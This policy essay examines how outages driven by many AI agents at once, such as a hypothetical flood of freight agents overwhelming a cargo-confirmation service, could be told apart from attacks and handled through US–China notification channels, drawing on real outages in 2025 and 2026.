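There appears to be no public account of a 2026 outage clearly caused by interactions among many AI agents. The closest documented case happened on 17 August at GitHub, a site where developers store, test and share code. Traffic reached a new peak, and a component in one data centre failed to scale with it. According to GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*, errors in some services then caused users' software to repeat its requests in a loop, which added traffic during the recovery. GitHub (2026) reported in its monthly review of outages that engineers got "broad and immediate recovery" when they shut down the saturated equipment and blocked the requests causing the repeats.

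Agents probably contributed to the load. Commits, or saved changes to code, had risen from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion. ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* quotes GitHub's chief technology officer, Vladimir Fedorov, as saying in April that the use of agents had "accelerated sharply". GitHub had first planned for ten times its old capacity, but realised by February that it needed thirty times. It has described the August outage as a failure to add capacity in time, and has not blamed agents for it.

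Two smaller GitHub failures that month are relevant to anyone who has to explain an outage quickly. On 20 August, the screens showing the progress of GitHub's cloud coding agents fell behind for at least 54 organisations, although the agents kept working. If an official had asked those customers what their agents were doing, some would have unknowingly given an out-of-date answer. A week later, more than half of GitHub's requests to the Chinese model Kimi K3 failed at the peak of a fault at the company serving it. Customers who let GitHub choose a model noticed nothing, because GitHub sent their requests to a different one. Redirecting requests is sensible for one product, but if many products switched their agents to the same model at once, they could overwhelm its provider too.

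AI Incident Database's *Kiro* page lists a reported 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to an AWS cost-tracking tool in mainland China, allegedly after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon replied that a user had set access permissions incorrectly, that any developer tool could have caused the same problem, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon repeated its denial to Reuters in February, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*. The case crossed the US–China border, but it involved one tool and one minor service, so it was not an emergent outage. People still disagreed two months later about whether AI had caused it, so a warning system cannot depend on settling that question first.

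The grounding of American flights on 13 November 2026 shows that people can end an outage before they understand it. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) records that the Federal Aviation Administration's network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Even this low rate disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the agency's 22 main control centres. The network's operator, L3Harris, found excess traffic at two sites and blocked both, and the network stabilised. Three days later, Scribner's *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026) reported that a new router at one site was at the centre of the investigation and that the agency was still looking for the root cause.

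Many organisations also reacted to a single signal that month, though at human speed. After AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, they hurried to install fixes. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said this was why the National Security Agency's network had failed to come back up. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could take. Each organisation was right to hurry, and because people did the work, the rush was spread over days. AI agents could produce a similar rush within seconds.

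*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, sorts such failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists information asymmetries, network effects and destabilising dynamics among the risk factors. A port jam combines the first two kinds of failure. The freight companies all want a working booking service but fail to coordinate, and they are in conflict because each wants its own cargo to move first. No company can see how much load the others are adding, which is an information asymmetry. The companies do not collude, but an investigator might suspect it, because thousands of agents doing the same thing in the same second look as if somebody gave an order.

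### An invented outage, minute by minute

The following case is hypothetical. It extends the port case to two countries, and its numbers serve only to show the mechanism.

It is 9 a.m. on a winter Tuesday in Beijing and 8 p.m. on Monday in Washington. China's maritime authorities announce that naval exercises will close part of the Taiwan Strait for a week. Six logistics companies of equal size, three American, two Chinese and one Danish, run 80,000 freight agents between them. Every agent reads the announcement within seconds and starts looking for another route.

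The agents all use one service in Singapore to confirm who owns a cargo and whether anyone has paid for it. American and Chinese ports will not release containers without this confirmation. Banks in both countries wait for it before paying for cargo, and when those payments pile up, card payments on the same bank systems slow down.

The service can answer 2,000 requests a second, and refusing a request takes a tenth as much work as answering one. Ports and banks send 1,200 requests a second. On a normal day each agent checks the service every two minutes, which adds about 670, so everyone gets an answer. But alternative routes are now filling up fast, and each agent starts checking every four seconds, which brings the agents' requests to 20,000 a second. Even refusing all 21,200 requests would take more work than the service can do, so it answers nobody.

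The defence ministers in both capitals have to brief their leaders at the end of the first hour.

| | After 10 minutes | After one hour | After six hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service in Singapore | Requests have risen elevenfold. | The requests come from rented servers in several countries. | It has limited how often agents can check, and is answering again. |
| Logistics companies | Each sees its own bookings fail and blames the service. | Two notice that their agents are checking very often. None has seen another's logs. | Their combined logs show that all the agents reacted to the same announcement. |
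| Ports and banks | Container releases and some payments have stopped. | Staff are handling urgent cases by hand. | They know how large the backlog is. |
| Washington | Several ports have reported a failure. | A third of the traffic comes from Chinese data centres, and China has just announced naval exercises. | An accident is the likeliest explanation, but somebody may have exploited it. |
| Beijing | A port has begun preparing its report. | A third of the traffic comes from American data centres, and Washington objects to the exercises. | Officials have reached the same view as Washington. |

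The most dangerous moment is the end of the first hour, when each government has reason to suspect the other but too little information to clear it. The outage's timing does little to distinguish an attack from an accident. It looks especially suspicious because a real attack might well begin with an exercise, but the exercise also set off the accident.

Ten minutes into the outage, logs held by different parties already contain almost everything investigators will learn by the sixth hour, but the investigators have no way to combine them.

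### What the case requires

No published proposal appears to work out the rules for this kind of outage. The requirements below are inferences from the invented case and the real outages.

The rule for sending a notice should be based on an incident's effects. In the test designed by Gomez and colleagues, assessors first ask whether AI helped to cause the incident. Ten minutes into an outage, a duty officer in Washington could not answer that, but she would know that ports and payments had stopped. Under a workable rule, a government would send notice when a listed service, such as payments, ports, power or air traffic, has failed across a region for ten minutes and nobody has established a purely domestic cause.

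This would produce some notices about outages that have nothing to do with AI, but probably not too many. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) cites data from Downdetector, a site that collects users' complaints, which suggest that five major outages in 30 days is typical for the United States. If all of them qualified, Washington would send about 60 notices a year. A duty office could easily handle that, and its staff would get regular practice with real events.

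Someone also has to combine the companies' data. Gomez and colleagues observe that in some incidents no single actor can see both how a danger develops and the harm it does. In the invented case, the harm appears at the ports, but the data needed to explain it is spread across six companies. A government cyber agency could ask each company for five facts: which service its agents are contacting, when the requests jumped, how often they repeat, how many agents are running, and what outside information the agents last read. None of these would identify a customer. If the companies had agreed to this beforehand and each answered within fifteen minutes, the agency could spot the announcement before the ministers' briefings. Companies that first heard of the request during an outage would probably consult their lawyers before answering.

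The companies also have to slow their agents down. In the hypothetical case, neither government can arrange that alone, because each can persuade only its own companies to go back to checking every two minutes.

| Who slows down | Requests that get an answer |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | None |
| The two Chinese companies | About 1 in 25 |
| The three American companies | About 1 in 12 |
| All five | About 1 in 3 |
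| All six | All |

With one request in three getting through, a port would still work, but slowly. Different numbers would change these results, but whenever the agents belong to companies in both countries, the two governments can do more together than either can alone. A company that refuses to slow down benefits when the others do. If the other five slowed down, the Danish company's agents would get about two-thirds of all the answers. A government's request might therefore work better if the Singapore service also limited everyone equally.

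The duty officer needs authority to send a notice before anyone knows the cause. On the night of the grounding, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told reporters that there was "nothing completely certain right now" but that it didn't look like a cyberattack, according to ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 4 hours* (2026). The officer should be able to send a rival a statement like that without a minister's approval. Early statements are often wrong, but the officer can reduce that risk by reporting what has stopped working and leaving explanations for later.

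An affected state also needs a right to ask questions. In the invented case both states are affected, so they may question each other at the same time, and each might think the other is avoiding its question. The two governments could agree not to treat a question as an accusation or an answer as an admission, and each could agree to answer within ten minutes even if it has also asked a question. "We don't know yet, and will write again at 8.40" would count as an answer.

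The notification link has to keep working during the outage. For nearly three hours in October 2025, AWS customers could not open a support case to report that their systems were down. The support centre had moved to another region as planned, but a program that checked accounts returned wrong results and locked out legitimate users. AWS had prepared for that program to fail, but not for it to return wrong results. Later that day, callers to companies using AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. Signal, a messaging app that officials might try in an emergency, was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*.

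A link between governments should therefore avoid commercial cloud services and have its own way of confirming who is calling. The Institute for Security and Technology, which published the essay by Kelly and colleagues, has a project, CATALINK, to build a resilient global system for crisis communication. The logistics companies and the service in Singapore also have to reach the duty officer, and they would probably try ordinary phones, email and cloud accounts. Each should have a second route and test it with the first switched off.

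Finally, the governments need a way to correct and close a notice. Honest accounts often differ in small ways. GitHub has given two lengths for its August outage, 7 hours 47 minutes and 7 hours 35 minutes. The FAA's statement puts the halt to departures at about 3.30 p.m., while ABC News puts the order at 3.54. A suspicious government could take such differences as signs of a cover story, so the two sides should agree to treat early figures as estimates and expect corrections.

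Closing a notice should take two messages, one reporting that engineers have removed the cause and another that services have returned to normal. In AWS's case, these would have been almost twelve hours apart. A later review could follow the international aviation rule, cited by Gomez and colleagues, that investigators examine near misses without assigning blame. The review should also let both sides record that they still disagree about the cause, as Amazon and its critics do about Kiro.

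### The first notice

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a common form from existing ones, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. Those are a good basis for a full report. The first notice has to be shorter, because the sender may not know whether AI played any part. Here is a draft, filled in as Washington might send it at 8.20 p.m., twenty minutes into the invented outage:

- Effects: Five American ports have stopped releasing containers. Some bank and card payments are failing. We know of no injuries.
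- Times: The failure began at about 8.00 p.m. in Washington (9.00 a.m. in Beijing) and is continuing.
- Systems: A cargo confirmation service in Singapore is not answering. Ports and banks that use it have slowed or stopped.
- Unknown: We do not know the cause, whether AI agents contributed, whether anyone intended this, or whether Chinese ports have the same problem.
- Steps taken: Ports are releasing urgent cargo by hand. We have asked companies for traffic data.
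- Posture of forces: To follow by 8.45 p.m.
- Contact: The duty officer's name and two ways to reach her. She will write again at 8.40 p.m., even if nothing has changed.

The effects come first partly because they are evidence of whether the outage was an attack. Suppose the American defence secretary, in this tense week, puts the chance of an attack at 60 per cent, and Beijing reports that Chinese ports and payments have failed too. If an accident would hit both countries 80 per cent of the time, and an attacker would do comparable damage to itself only 10 per cent of the time, the chance of an attack falls to about 16 per cent. American companies with offices in Shanghai could confirm within minutes that payments there were failing. An attacker might accept some damage at home as cover, so the report would not rule out an attack, but it would be much harder to fake than a denial.

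The field on force posture is the most sensitive, because a civilian duty officer cannot speak for the military. If governments filled it in only sometimes, a blank would look alarming. Both should therefore write "to follow" in every first notice and use the next 25 minutes to get an answer from the defence ministry. The answer must be true even if commanders have raised the alert level because of the outage, since telling the rival is safer than letting it find out by satellite.

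The sender should leave out the names of companies, customers and AI models, and any description of the weakness that caused the failure. The other government doesn't need these details to understand the first message, and companies will be slower to share data if they expect a rival state to read their names. If engineers find a way for the other side to block the traffic, they should pass it on in a separate technical call.

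The first notice should also not guess at the cause or give an assurance that nothing hostile is happening. An attack can happen in the same month as an accident. While American officials were explaining the November outages, somebody broke into an unclassified CIA system, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported. That unrelated break-in would have made a broad assurance about the month wrong, and the rival might have stopped trusting the accurate parts of the notice too.

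Uncertainty is easily lost when officials rely on public statements instead. The day after Mullin said that nothing was certain, China's English-language state broadcaster CGTN reported in *US airspace now 'opened up,' transportation secretary says* (2026) that top officials had clarified that a cyberattack was not the cause. That conclusion seems to have been right, but the report left out Mullin's uncertainty. A form could avoid this with a few fixed phrases, such as "not known", "likely" and "confirmed", that the two governments had translated together in advance.

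### The three models on the same clock

Rules of conduct on the naval model would help least with the outage itself, because every agent could obey them and the service would still fail. The naval duty to give several days' notice of dangerous activity would not prevent the jam, because the agents would react within seconds of the announcement whenever it came. Earlier notice would still help, because fewer people would mistake a jam five days before the exercises for the start of an attack. If American and Chinese warships were near each other in the strait, the rules might also keep a collision from adding to the crisis while both ministers waited for news.

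A leaders' hotline would do little in the first ten minutes, because a slow booking service would not seem serious enough to report to a president. A duty to report one's own AI accidents would not help then either, because neither government would yet know that its companies' agents were involved. After an hour, each leader could say that they had ordered no attack, but that is weak evidence, and neither would have the logs. Only the leaders, however, could promise to keep their forces where they were until a stated time. That promise would be more useful than anything an engineer could send if a minister was about to recommend retaliation.

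The technical channel comes closest to what governments would need in the first hour. Its engineers could compare traffic data, notice that both countries had the same problem and agree when each would ask its companies to slow their agents. But its use is voluntary, and a cautious official might decide that 80,000 agents did not meet the channel's definition, which requires a single AI system. Elmgren and Koh also acknowledge that a government that knows little about what its own companies are doing could cause confusion. And the engineers could not say what the two militaries were doing, which is what the ministers would most want to know.

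In this case, it would be best to send the first notice through the technical channel after 20 minutes and keep the leaders' line for a promise about forces before the hour is up. The two offices would need to see each other's messages, or a president might deny something that an engineer had already confirmed. Two of the most important parties, the service in Singapore and the Danish company, would still be outside the system. The service could end the outage by limiting how often anyone can check it. The Danish company's agents would prevent two in three requests from being answered, even if Washington and Beijing had persuaded all their own companies to slow down. A US–China channel therefore also needs a current list of telephone numbers in other countries.
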